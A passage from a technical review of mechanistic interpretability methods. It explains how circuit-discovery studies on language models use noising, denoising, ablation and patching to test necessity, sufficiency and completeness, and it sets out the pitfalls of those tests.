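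*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a related result in a simplified model, where patching any one component can change the answer although ablating any one does not. In its example the margin is −1, and ablating any one component raises it by 0.5. A patch also brings in the component's value from another prompt, and if that raises the margin by, say, 1.5, the answer changes. A researcher who saw only whether the answer changed could mistake this for an OR circuit, when the results differ because a patch raises the margin more than an ablation does.

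### Sorting the edges of GPT-2 small into gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, turned the AND and OR cases into a method for labelling the edges of a real circuit. They take a receiver, meaning a component with several incoming edges, and ask how its effect on the output depends on the components that send to it:

- **AND gate:** the receiver has an effect only if all its senders are intact.
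- **OR gate:** the receiver keeps its effect as long as one sender is intact.
- **ADDER gate:** each sender contributes separately. Removing one weakens the receiver's effect, and removing all of them reduces it to zero.

Their Corollary 1 states that noising and denoising both find every edge of the ADDER gates. Noising also finds every edge of the AND gates but not every edge of the OR gates, and the reverse holds for denoising.

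Corollary 2 describes the smallest circuit that does well on each measure. A faithful circuit must reproduce the behaviour when everything else is ablated, so it needs all the AND edges, all the ADDER edges and any one edge from each OR gate. Chen and colleagues measure completeness by how badly the model performs once the circuit is removed. A complete circuit needs all the ADDER edges, only one edge from each AND gate, and all the OR edges, because any OR edge left in the model would keep its gate working. A search for a small, faithful circuit will therefore tend to discard redundant edges, even though the model uses them.

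How much of a gate a search finds also depends on the search algorithm. Chen and colleagues compare three types. Greedy searches such as ACDC (Conmy and colleagues) test edges one at a time, removing each rejected edge before testing the next. Linear estimates such as EAP use gradients to approximate each edge's effect with all the others intact. Mask methods such as EdgePruning train a weight for each edge that determines whether the edge stays.

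| Type of search | AND edges by noising | OR edges by noising | AND edges by denoising | OR edges by denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (ACDC) | All | One | One | All |
| Linear estimate (EAP) | All | None | None | All |
| Learned mask (EdgePruning) | All | One | One | All |

All three find the ADDER edges in both directions. The greedy search keeps only the last OR edge it reaches, because deleting the others has made that edge necessary. Which edge survives therefore depends on the order of the search. Conmy and colleagues reported this limitation of their own method, ACDC, in 2023. They built a one-layer transformer in which an MLP block computes OR over two heads. ACDC recovered one head, and a gradient-based method recovered neither.

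Chen and colleagues address this by running both tests and keeping an edge if it matters in either. In ACDC, they add an edge's noising effect to its denoising effect and delete the edge only if the total is below the threshold. For EAP they add the two gradient estimates, and for EdgePruning they average two separately trained masks. This takes at most twice as much computation as the original search. They label edges found only by noising as AND edges, those found only by denoising as OR edges, and those found by both as ADDER edges.

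On the indirect-object task, removing a 100-edge circuit that EAP had found by noising left GPT-2 small with 74% accuracy. Removing a circuit of the same size found by the combined search left 51%, so the combined circuit contained more of what the model was using. For ACDC, the accuracies were 73% and 63%. Denoising alone came close to the combined search on this measure, with 53% for EAP, but its circuits were much less faithful. The combined circuits were about as faithful as those from noising and varied less across random seeds.

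### How far the gate labels can be trusted

Chen and colleagues checked the labels by removing one or two edges into the same receiver and measuring that receiver's remaining effect on the output. They used KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

| Label | Both edges intact | One edge removed | Both edges removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0 |
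| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 or 0.36 | 0 |

The results are close to the definitions, but part of this match follows from how the edges were selected. An edge gets the AND label because noising it has a large effect and denoising it does not, so a large loss after removing one such edge is expected. The joint removal in the OR row is more informative because it shows that edges with little individual effect matter together.

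The labels also fit what Wang and colleagues had inferred about the heads. In the circuit that ACDC recovered, AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions. For example, a head that continues repeated patterns needed input both from heads that detect a repeated word and from heads that look at the previous word. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, as one would expect if those heads were interchangeable.

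The measured proportions of the gates varied more between methods than between tasks. In 1,000-edge circuits for the indirect-object task, EdgePruning produced 605 ADDER edges, while ACDC divided its edges more evenly, into groups of 259, 312 and 429. Across three tasks, the largest group made up 61–63% of EdgePruning's edges and 40–43% of ACDC's. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to the algorithms. EdgePruning, for instance, scores edges individually, which puts edges that share a gate's effect at a disadvantage. The proportions therefore don't measure how often each kind of gate occurs in GPT-2 small.

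The balance of AND and OR edges is also hard to interpret because it depends on the sizes of the noising and denoising circuits. Chen and colleagues aim for circuits of about the same size, because otherwise many ADDER edges would appear in only one circuit and be mislabelled as AND or OR. But if the two circuits have exactly the same number of edges, the number found only in the first must equal the number found only in the second, so the counts of AND and OR edges would be equal in any model. A large difference between the counts would mainly show that the circuits differed in size.

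Despite these limits, *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the labels to Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B to estimate whether two tasks make conflicting demands on the same components.

### What both tests together still miss

Chen and colleagues say their combined procedure can fully recover all three kinds of gate, and in the preprint they add that any circuit can be represented as a combination of them. However, a search of this kind can miss inputs, as it does in the two-of-three circuit. Noising an edge from A has no effect, and neither does denoising it, so the edge's total effect is zero, which is below any threshold.

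The combined version of ACDC would do slightly better than that, because it leaves rejected edges out. Suppose it tests A, B and D in that order and rejects A. In the clean run, C then has only B and D, so noising either one matters. In the corrupted run, A's signal is now present, so denoising either B or D completes a pair. The search therefore keeps the edges from B and D, but the circuit is missing A. It also mislabels the two kept edges as ADDER, because each matters in both directions.

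The usual scores would not reveal the error. B and D are enough for the behaviour, so the circuit is perfectly faithful. Removing them leaves only A, which is not enough, so the circuit is also perfectly complete by Chen and colleagues' measure. In general, if a gate needs $k$ of $n$ signals, a circuit needs only $k$ of the $n$ edges to be faithful and $n-k+1$ to be complete. Unless $k$ is 1 or $n$, a circuit can be both without containing all the inputs.

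Wang and colleagues' original definition of completeness would reveal that the circuit omits A. It requires the circuit and the full model to behave alike after a researcher removes the same components from both. Without B, the circuit has only D and fails, while the full model has A and D and still works. Chen and colleagues avoided this definition because scores based on a small sample of removals varied widely. Their replacement is more stable but tests only the removal of the whole circuit.

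The two-of-three rule can be written with AND and OR gates, as (A AND B) OR (A AND D) OR (B AND D), but the network contains no separate component for each bracket. All three edges run directly into C, and none of the three gate definitions describes how C combines them. Chen and colleagues concede in the version published at NeurIPS 2025 that other gates may exist, and they mention XOR, which is active when exactly one of its two inputs is active. Removing one input from an XOR gate changes its output, and so does restoring one when both are absent. The procedure would therefore label both edges ADDER.

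Single interventions can also miss components in circuits made only of the approved gates. The preprint's analysis assumes that each receiver connects directly to the output, because effects are hard to isolate when there are further gates between them. The circuit C = A AND (B OR D) violates this assumption if a separate component computes the OR. Noising B has no effect because D still activates the OR gate, and denoising B has no effect because A is still corrupted. The same is true of D, so single interventions miss both inputs to the OR gate because an AND gate follows it.

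This arrangement appears in Chen and colleagues' results, where several interchangeable heads feed a receiver through an OR gate, and a later head combines receivers of that type with other inputs by AND. They also note that greedy denoising may miss OR gates that lie beneath AND gates.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the noising effect minus the denoising effect measures how much a component's influence depends on the rest of the network. The difference is positive for an AND input, negative for an OR input and zero for an ADDER input. It is also zero for an input to the two-of-three circuit, where both effects are zero, so the difference alone cannot distinguish that input from an ADDER input.

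Single patches reach few of the possible combinations of activations. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) calculate how much this leaves open in an idealised case, where the output is a polynomial of degree 3 or less in the activations and each activation depends linearly on earlier ones. With two components, the polynomial has 10 coefficients, and patching one component at a time places only 7 independent constraints on them. With five components, it has 56 coefficients and patching gives 16 constraints, which leaves 71% of the possibilities untested.

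Real models were less extreme. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, single patches always placed some constraint on the interactions that Kadu and colleagues considered, though often a weak one. In 171 of the runs, the interaction they predicted from the connection between two components was over ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched both components as when they patched only one.

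Kadu and colleagues then tested one connection in the indirect-object circuit directly. They changed an earlier head and measured how much this altered the effect of a later head, which copies the right name to the output. With the later head's own output held fixed, its effect changed by only 2.6% of its typical size in the median run. They describe this result as exploratory.

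## How published circuit studies test necessity and sufficiency

Researchers don't know in advance which components of a trained model produce a behaviour, so they judge a proposed circuit by how well the model still performs the behaviour when they keep only the circuit, and by how much performance drops when they remove all or part of it. Wang and colleagues used three criteria to test their indirect-object circuit in 2022, and later studies mostly use some version of them.

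### Three criteria for the indirect-object circuit

The circuit uses three main classes of attention heads to find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that is left. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this signal to the last word, where it keeps the name mover heads from attending to "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" instead and copy that name to the output. Four other classes make up the rest of the 26 heads. One class makes the right name less likely, and another, the backup heads, takes over the copying when a researcher ablates the name movers.

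Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when the heads in circuit $C$ run normally and every other head outputs its average over sentences with three unrelated names. For the full model, $F(M)$ is 3.56. The first criterion, faithfulness, requires a small gap between the two:

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

The gap between the two average logit differences was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. This sufficiency test ablated only the attention heads outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues left all the MLP blocks running, and GPT-2 small cannot do the task without the last eleven of them, so the 26 heads are sufficient only when combined with MLP blocks. The score also compares two averages, so errors in opposite directions on different sentences can cancel.

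The second criterion, completeness, requires that the circuit and the model stay alike when a researcher removes the same set of components $K$ from both:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \ \text{is small for every } K \subseteq C$$

The third, minimality, requires that each component $v$ in the circuit matters after the removal of some set $K$ of other components:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \ \text{is large for some } K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}$$

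Wang and colleagues explain the role of $K$ with an imaginary model that contains two identical chains of components, $C_1$ and $C_2$, joined by OR. Either chain is faithful alone, so a researcher who has found only $C_1$ would not learn from a faithfulness test that $C_2$ is missing. Removing $K = C_1$ from both the circuit and the model exposes the omission, because the circuit is then empty while the model still works through $C_2$. Minimality needs $K for the same reason. Removing one component of $C_1$ from the full circuit $C_1 \cup C_2$ changes nothing, and the same is true of $C_2$, so every component would look superfluous. If $K = C_2$ is removed first, removing a component of $C_1$ destroys the behaviour.

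| Criterion | What the researcher removes | Result if the circuit passes | Property tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Everything outside the circuit | The behaviour stays | Sufficiency of the circuit |
| Completeness, $K$ = the whole circuit | The circuit | The model does as badly as with no heads at all | Necessity of the circuit |
| Completeness, smaller $K$ | The same part of circuit and model | Both change by the same amount | Whether the circuit omits anything |
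| Minimality | One component, after removing $K$ | The behaviour weakens | Necessity of the component in a reduced circuit |

The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues tried ten random sets, each class of heads in turn, and ten sets that a greedy search built node by node to maximise the gap. The random sets and the classes gave small gaps, but the greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the whole behaviour. The circuit therefore failed the hardest of the three tests. The sets with large gaps mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what they had in common.

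"Interpretability in the Wild" also scored a simpler circuit that leaves out the backup heads and the heads that oppose the correct name. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so choosing by faithfulness alone would mean picking the circuit with known omissions. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads revealed those omissions, but when a greedy search chose the heads to remove, both circuits did about equally badly.

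Every head in the full circuit scored at least 1% of the original logit difference on minimality. This test was lenient, because 1% is only about 0.04 and the researchers could choose the set $K$ separately for each head to bring out its effect. For most heads they used the class the head belongs to, and for the others they picked a set by hand. The result shows that each head can contribute in some reduced version of the circuit, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 small needs the head.

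The three scores don't test whether the heads perform the functions attributed to them. To test this, Wang and colleagues wrote prompts in which both names occur twice. In one, John and Mary go to a store, an extra sentence mentions that Mary had a good day, and the model must name the person John then gave milk to. If the model detects the wrong name by its repetition, repeating both names should make errors more likely. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of such prompts, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

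### Restoring a fact and editing it

Also in 2022, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied the restoration test to factual recall. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising. The researcher runs the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", then runs it again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle". In this example, which comes from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, the probability of "Seattle" falls from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then copies a hidden state $v_{t,\ell}$, from token $t$ and layer $\ell$ of the clean run, into the noised run:

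$$\text{tracing effect} = p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r, v_{t,\ell}) - p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r)$$

Here $o$ is the right answer, $s_{\text{noise}}$ the noised subject and $r$ the rest of the prompt. On 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, the right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run. Restoring the most effective state at the subject's last token brought that average back to 19.5%. When tracing MLP blocks, researchers restore several neighbouring layers together, typically five or ten.

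A large tracing effect, like any denoising result, does not show that the restored state is necessary. Meng and colleagues nevertheless used the tracing results to decide where to change a fact. Their editing method, ROME, rewrites the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, the tracing results pointed to layer 6.

Hase and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing predicts editing success, using 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing a layer should work best for facts with a strong tracing effect at that layer. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding each fact's tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

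ROME edits at layer 6 achieved 99% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability. Edits at every other layer tested except the last achieved over 96%, even where tracing had found little of the fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model has accumulated at other layers. They then redesigned the edit to resemble tracing, by adding noise to the subject and training the weights to produce the true answer anyway. Tracing results were most informative for this edit, but they still explained only about 3% more of the variation in edit success.

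Tracing and editing both demonstrate sufficiency, but for different outcomes. Restoring a state is enough to recover the original answer in a corrupted run, and editing a weight matrix is enough to produce a new answer in an intact run. Success at tracing did not predict success at editing, and neither experiment removed anything to test whether the model needed it.

### Comparison with random circuits

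A faithfulness gap of 0.46 is hard to judge without knowing what other circuits would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. Two were synthetic circuits in networks that researchers had compiled from a known program. The other four came from trained transformers: the indirect-object circuit, the greater-than circuit for completing years, an induction circuit that continues repeated patterns, and a docstring circuit that predicts variable names in Python documentation.

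Three of the tests are strict. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full model should each outscore the other on about half the prompts. With $\Delta$ as the circuit's score minus the model's, this means

$$\left|P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| < 0.1$$

The independence test concerns necessity. If the circuit alone performs the task, then after it is removed, the remaining network's scores should be statistically independent of the full model's scores. Poor performance is not enough to pass, because the remaining network must keep no trace of the task. For the minimality test, the researchers add a random path, which presumably does nothing, to the circuit. They then compare the effect of removing each of the circuit's original edges with the effect of removing an edge from that path.

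| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The passes in the first two columns are weaker evidence than the failures. A circuit passes when the test detects no discrepancy, but a test with too few prompts can miss a discrepancy that exists. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

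About 20% of the edges in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, could be deleted with little effect on faithfulness. This is compatible with the minimality scores of Wang and colleagues, who tested heads rather than edges and, before testing each head, removed a set $K$ chosen to expose that head's effect.

The other two tests are less strict, because a circuit only has to do better than random circuits. To pass the sufficiency test, a circuit had to be more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges. For necessity, Shi and colleagues compared the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model,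 and all but the docstring circuit passed when they came from the whole model.

In the necessity comparison for the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating only the circuit. This happened when the replacement values came from a corrupted prompt, but not when they were zeros. Shi and colleagues concluded that a circuit can't be judged solely by the damage from removing it.

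A circuit's high score can be less impressive when compared with the scores of random circuits of the same size. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a small transformer that recognises particle jets from top quarks. Six of its 16 heads recovered 97.3% of the full model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random top-quark jet above a random background jet. But guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a circuit that did nothing would recover at least half. The chosen set scored at the 96th percentile of random six-head sets, so roughly 300 of the 8,008 possible sets would probably do as well.

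Necessity tests also need controls. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) criticises an earlier study of models that take images as input for comparing its chosen heads with only one random set of 20 heads. A drop in performance after disabling some heads may mean only that the model relies on them for every task, not just the one being tested.

### One ratio for keeping and removing

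Marks, Rager and colleagues put the two tests on a common scale in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025. Their components were features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. For any set of components $H$ that keeps running while the rest is ablated, the score is

$$\text{faithfulness}(H) = \frac{F(H) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

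where $F(\varnothing)$ is the result with everything ablated. With $H = C$, the score measures sufficiency and should be close to 1. With $H = M \setminus C$, the researcher has removed the circuit, and a score close to 0 indicates necessity. Marks and colleagues called this second use completeness.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) gives the definition of completeness now in use, under which a circuit is complete if ablating it does as much damage as ablating every component under consideration. This differs from the word's earlier meaning because the test, like Chen and colleagues' measure, removes the circuit only as a whole. It takes far less computation than a search over subsets.

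The MIB benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues published in 2025 to compare methods for finding circuits, uses the same ratio with $H = C$. Its two scores for circuits in language models combine results over a range of circuit sizes. One rewards high performance at small sizes and the other closeness to the full model. Both are computed by keeping the circuit and ablating everything else, so a method can rank first on either score without any test of necessity.

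### Small necessary sets and large sufficient ones

Two studies from 2026 ran both tests on the same ranking of components and found that the two tests identified sets of very different sizes. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied how models distinguish living agents from inanimate causes. "The victim was examined by the" calls for a person, while "The victim was blinded by the" calls for a thing or an event. They measured the average logit of over 400 nouns for people minus the average logit of over 400 inanimate nouns. They kept only the pairs of prompts on which a model favored the correct kind of noun both times (between 45% and 50% of pairs), and ranked the edges of four models by estimated importance.

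The sufficiency test copied the clean values of the top edges into the corrupted run, adding edges until 85% of the effect returned. Qwen 3 4B needed 1.74% of its edges, and the other three models needed between 7% and 13%. The necessity test put corrupted values on the top edges of the clean run. Twenty edges were enough to bring faithfulness below 0.1 in every model.

| Model | Edges in the sufficient circuit | Faithfulness after ablating the top 20 | After ablating the most damaging other 20 |
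|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1,342 | 0.014 | 0.712 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 0.031 | 0.741 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 0.056 | 0.696 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 0.015 | 0.583 |

The last column is a good control. Punzo and colleagues ablated the edges ranked 21 to 40, then 41 to 60, and so on up to 200, along with 100 random sets of 20 from the same range. The most damaging of these ablations left well over half of the effect in place. They also deleted the sufficient circuit and searched what remained for another circuit that could do the task. The best one reached a faithfulness of 0.0004.

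In *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026) found a more extreme contrast in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They asked the models where one object lay relative to another, and swapped the two objects in the corrupted image. They ranked heads by how far each one restored the clean answer, then used the ratio from *Sparse Feature Circuits* to test both necessity and sufficiency. In Ministral, replacing the top 7 of 832 heads with their averages took the score below 0.1. In Gemma 3 4B, the median number of heads they had to replace across datasets was one of 272. But when they kept the top heads and ablated the others, the score rose above 0.5 only when they kept 71% to 100% of the heads.

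Part of the contrast fits the AND pattern, in which a few components achieve little alone but many others depend on them. The contrast makes "the circuit" ambiguous, though not contradictory, because for animacy in GPT-2 small the term could mean 20 edges or 1,342.

The design of the experiments also explains part of this. The two animacy sentences differ only in the verb, so all the information about the difference starts in the verb's vector. The edge from the input to the first MLP block ranked near the top in all four models, and cutting it removes much of the difference at its source. Punzo and colleagues found that this block contributes little directly to the final preference and seems to prepare information for later layers. The block's necessity is therefore better evidence of where the signal enters than of where the model computes its preference between a person and a thing.

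The size of the large sufficient sets also depends on the ranking. Both studies added components in order of their estimated or measured individual effect on the contrast. A head that supports the answer in the same way for both images has no effect on the contrast, so it enters the circuit late, even if the model fails the task without it. Seventy-one per cent is an upper limit on the size of the smallest sufficient set, because adding heads in a different order might have reached the same score with far fewer heads.

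Stöhr and colleagues amplified the signal in the 7 heads they had found necessary, which raised Ministral's accuracy on directional questions by 6.5 percentage points on average. Amplifying the same number of random heads did not reproduce the gain.

### Replacing faithfulness with a swap

Yao and colleagues avoided the keep-only test altogether. They studied how Pythia-1b, a model with a billion parameters, chooses "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". For each pair of sentences, they divide the probability of the verb that fits the first sentence by that of the verb that fits the second, which in this example means "is" and "are". Let $G$ be the logarithm of this ratio, averaged over all pairs. It is $G_b = +3.48$ when the model reads the first sentence and $G_s = -3.48$ when it reads the second. They define

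$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G_b - G_{\text{avg}}}{G_b} \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G_b - G_{\text{swap}}}{G_b - G_s}$$

$G_{\text{avg}}$ is the result on the first sentence when the circuit's activations are set to their averages, and $G_{\text{swap}}$ is the result when they are set to their values from the second sentence. A sufficiency of 100% would mean that changing the circuit's activations had the same effect as changing the subject.

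They drop faithfulness because it requires ablating the circuit's complement, which is hard to define, especially when the candidate is a single component. To test one head that way, a researcher would have to decide how much of the rest of the model to switch off, and the result would depend mostly on that decision. The swap leaves the rest of the model running. This makes the test easier because the circuit gets all the support it normally has, but it also makes the test harder because any route outside the circuit still carries the original subject's number, which the swapped components have to outweigh.

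A very small circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head (head 7 in layer 13) did well by these measures. Replacing their activations with averages reduced $G$ from 3.48 to 0.76, for a necessity of 78%. Swapping in activations from the other sentence changed $G$ to −2.29, for a sufficiency of 83%. The head alone scored 67% for necessity and 68% for sufficiency. Yao and colleagues also scored the head together with all the neurons in the layers and positions they were considering, about 6,000 times as many neurons as in the small circuit, and got 83% and 88%.

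The comparison leaves out the first MLP block at the subject, which also ranked high for animacy, because ablating it damaged the model generally. Whether this block belongs in a circuit depends on whether a circuit should contain everything the behaviour needs or only what is specific to it. Yao and colleagues chose the second definition and describe their circuit as one route for the subject's number, not the complete mechanism. A second head, in layer 15, carries some of the same signal.

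### Scoring both properties on each example

All these scores are averages over prompts, so they cannot show whether a set of components is necessary and sufficient on the same prompts. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, scored both properties on each individual example. They gave the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B an image of a national flag and asked for the country's capital. As a control, they asked the same question with a plain grey image, and they kept only the examples that the model got right with the flag and wrong with the grey image.

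Their components are directions in the model's hidden states that correspond to a concept, such as Canada. In the necessity test, they replaced the part of the hidden state along those directions with its value from the grey-image run. The example passes, $N_i = 1$, if the answer becomes wrong. In the sufficiency test, they moved the same part from the flag run into the grey-image run, and the example passes, $S_i = 1$, if the answer becomes right. The joint rate counts the examples that pass both:

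$$\text{NSR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} N_i S_i$$

With 35 directions for the country, the transfer into the grey-image run recovered about 85% of the answers, but only 15% of the examples passed both tests. So in over four-fifths of the cases where transferring the country information was enough to produce the capital, the model could still produce it after that information was removed from those directions. Huang and Wang suggest that other components also supported the original answers. By contrast, the larger sets of directions for the capital itself recovered nearly every answer, and most examples that passed the necessity test also passed the sufficiency test.

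This is the OR pattern, the reverse of the animacy and direction results. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) reports something similar for learned features in a Gemma vision-language model. On GQA, a set of questions about images, keeping only the 64 highest-ranked features preserved the model's answer in 75.0% of examples, while removing the top 256 changed the prediction in only 38.3%. Ranking features by how strongly they were active gave lower figures on both tests, 48.3% and 8.3%, so the original ranking had picked out features that matter, but the model had other ways to reach most of its answers.

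### The same words for different measurements

Two more studies, both from 2026, use their own versions of the necessity and sufficiency tests. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* patches between clean and corrupted runs in both directions. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* tests sufficiency by adding features to neutral inputs. It measures the effect on a probe rather than on the model's output, so it makes no causal claim about which token the model predicts.

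| Study | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Punzo and colleagues | Corrupted values on the top edges | Clean values on the circuit's edges in the corrupted run |
| Stöhr and colleagues | Averages for the top heads | Averages for all the other heads |
| Yao and colleagues | Averages for the circuit | Values from the paired sentence |
| Huang and Wang | Grey-image values in the flag run | Flag values in the grey-image run |
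| *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* | Top features removed | Only the top features kept |
| *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* | Corrupted values in the clean run | Clean values in the corrupted run |
| *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* | Features removed where the relation is present | Features added to neutral inputs |

These seven studies use "sufficiency" for four different interventions: keeping only the chosen components, restoring them in a corrupted run, swapping them between two valid sentences, and adding them to an input that has nothing to do with the relation. The necessity tests always remove something, but they differ in what replaces it. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, the test stops the heads from attending to the image, but they can still pass on information from the text.

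The meaning of "faithfulness" also varies between papers. Wang and colleagues measured it as the gap between the circuit's performance and the model's, so their simpler indirect-object circuit, with a score of 0.1, nearly matched the model. Punzo and colleagues measure it as a ratio, so a score below 0.1 means that the behaviour has almost disappeared.

Researchers sometimes run the same experiment but disagree on whether it tests necessity or sufficiency. In the study of deductive reasoning, the researchers patch corrupted activations into a clean run and scale the resulting logit difference from 0 for the corrupted run to 1 for the clean run. They call this score Nec, and a lower value means that the component is more necessary. Yao and colleagues also patch activations from one input, "The keys", into a run on another, "The key", and their $G$ is also a logit difference. If "The key" counts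 as clean and "The keys" as corrupted, their sufficiency equals $1 - \text{Nec}$. The circuit they call 83% sufficient would have a Nec of 0.17 in the other study, which would count as strong evidence that it is necessary.

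## Components that pass the tests without carrying the mechanism

A test of a circuit should accept the components that produce the behaviour and reject those that have little to do with it. But components can pass the usual tests, and do much better than random components, for reasons unrelated to the mechanism a researcher is looking for.

### Neurons that hardly vary between questions

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". For each question, Yavuz measured the logit difference between the right and wrong letters and selected 12 neurons, mainly by how far that difference fell when each neuron was set to zero.

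Setting all 12 neurons to zero cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers left it unchanged. The individual neurons' effects added up almost exactly to the joint effect. The effects also carried over to rephrased questions, and to ten new questions, where the margin fell by 24%. In many circuit studies, this would count as good evidence that the neurons help the model recall capitals.

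But the margin did not change when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, whether those questions had the same correct letter or the opposite one. So the neurons did not seem to carry the choice of letter either.

The neurons' activations barely differed from one question to the next. Their median size was 2.53, and they typically differed from their average on the other questions by only 0.12. Zero ablation removes this nearly constant output, which the answer partly depends on. Neurons that do the same thing on every question would also be expected to transfer to new questions, so the transfer may not strengthen the case that these neurons carry the mechanism. The same neuron in layer 14 had the largest effect on all ten questions, even after Yavuz swapped the order of the options.

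The neurons are still necessary in the sense that the margin is smaller without their output. They might signal that the prompt is a two-option question, or do something more general. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities because every replacement value came from another capital question in the same format. Some groups of neurons do pass the control. In a second experiment, on questions that take two steps of reasoning, values from other questions lowered the margin substantially.

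### Circuits that unrelated tasks also need

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested whether a circuit matters more to its own task than to other tasks. It used five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, indirect object identification, questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions.

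For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated every component's importance and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the components in the top 10% on at least half of its prompts. They did this with two gradient-based methods, EAP-IG and RelP, and at two levels of detail. The components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks at the coarser level, and individual MLP neurons at the finer level.

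Removing a tenth of a model does some damage whichever tenth it is. Li and Subramani therefore compared each circuit $S$ with a random set $R$ from outside it, chosen to have the same size and the same mix of component types:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(R \text{ ablated}) - \text{acc}(S \text{ ablated})}{\text{acc}(\text{nothing ablated})}$$

Here acc is accuracy on 200 new prompts, and ablation means setting activations to zero. If a model scored 80% intact, 60% with the random set ablated and 20% with the circuit ablated, the circuit's necessity would be (60 − 20)/80, or 0.5.

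They then measured a specificity gap, the drop in a task's accuracy from ablating its own circuit minus the average drop from ablating the other five tasks' circuits. They also measured consistency, the share of a single prompt's important components that belong to the task's circuit.

| Components | Method | Consistency (median) | Necessity (mean) | Specificity gap (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
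| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Li and Subramani used EAP-IG to find circuits of heads and MLP blocks. The circuits were consistent and scored well on necessity, but ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. Unlike Yavuz's result, this does not depend on zero ablation. When Li and Subramani replaced activations with their averages instead of zeros, the difference in damage was still only 1.6 points.

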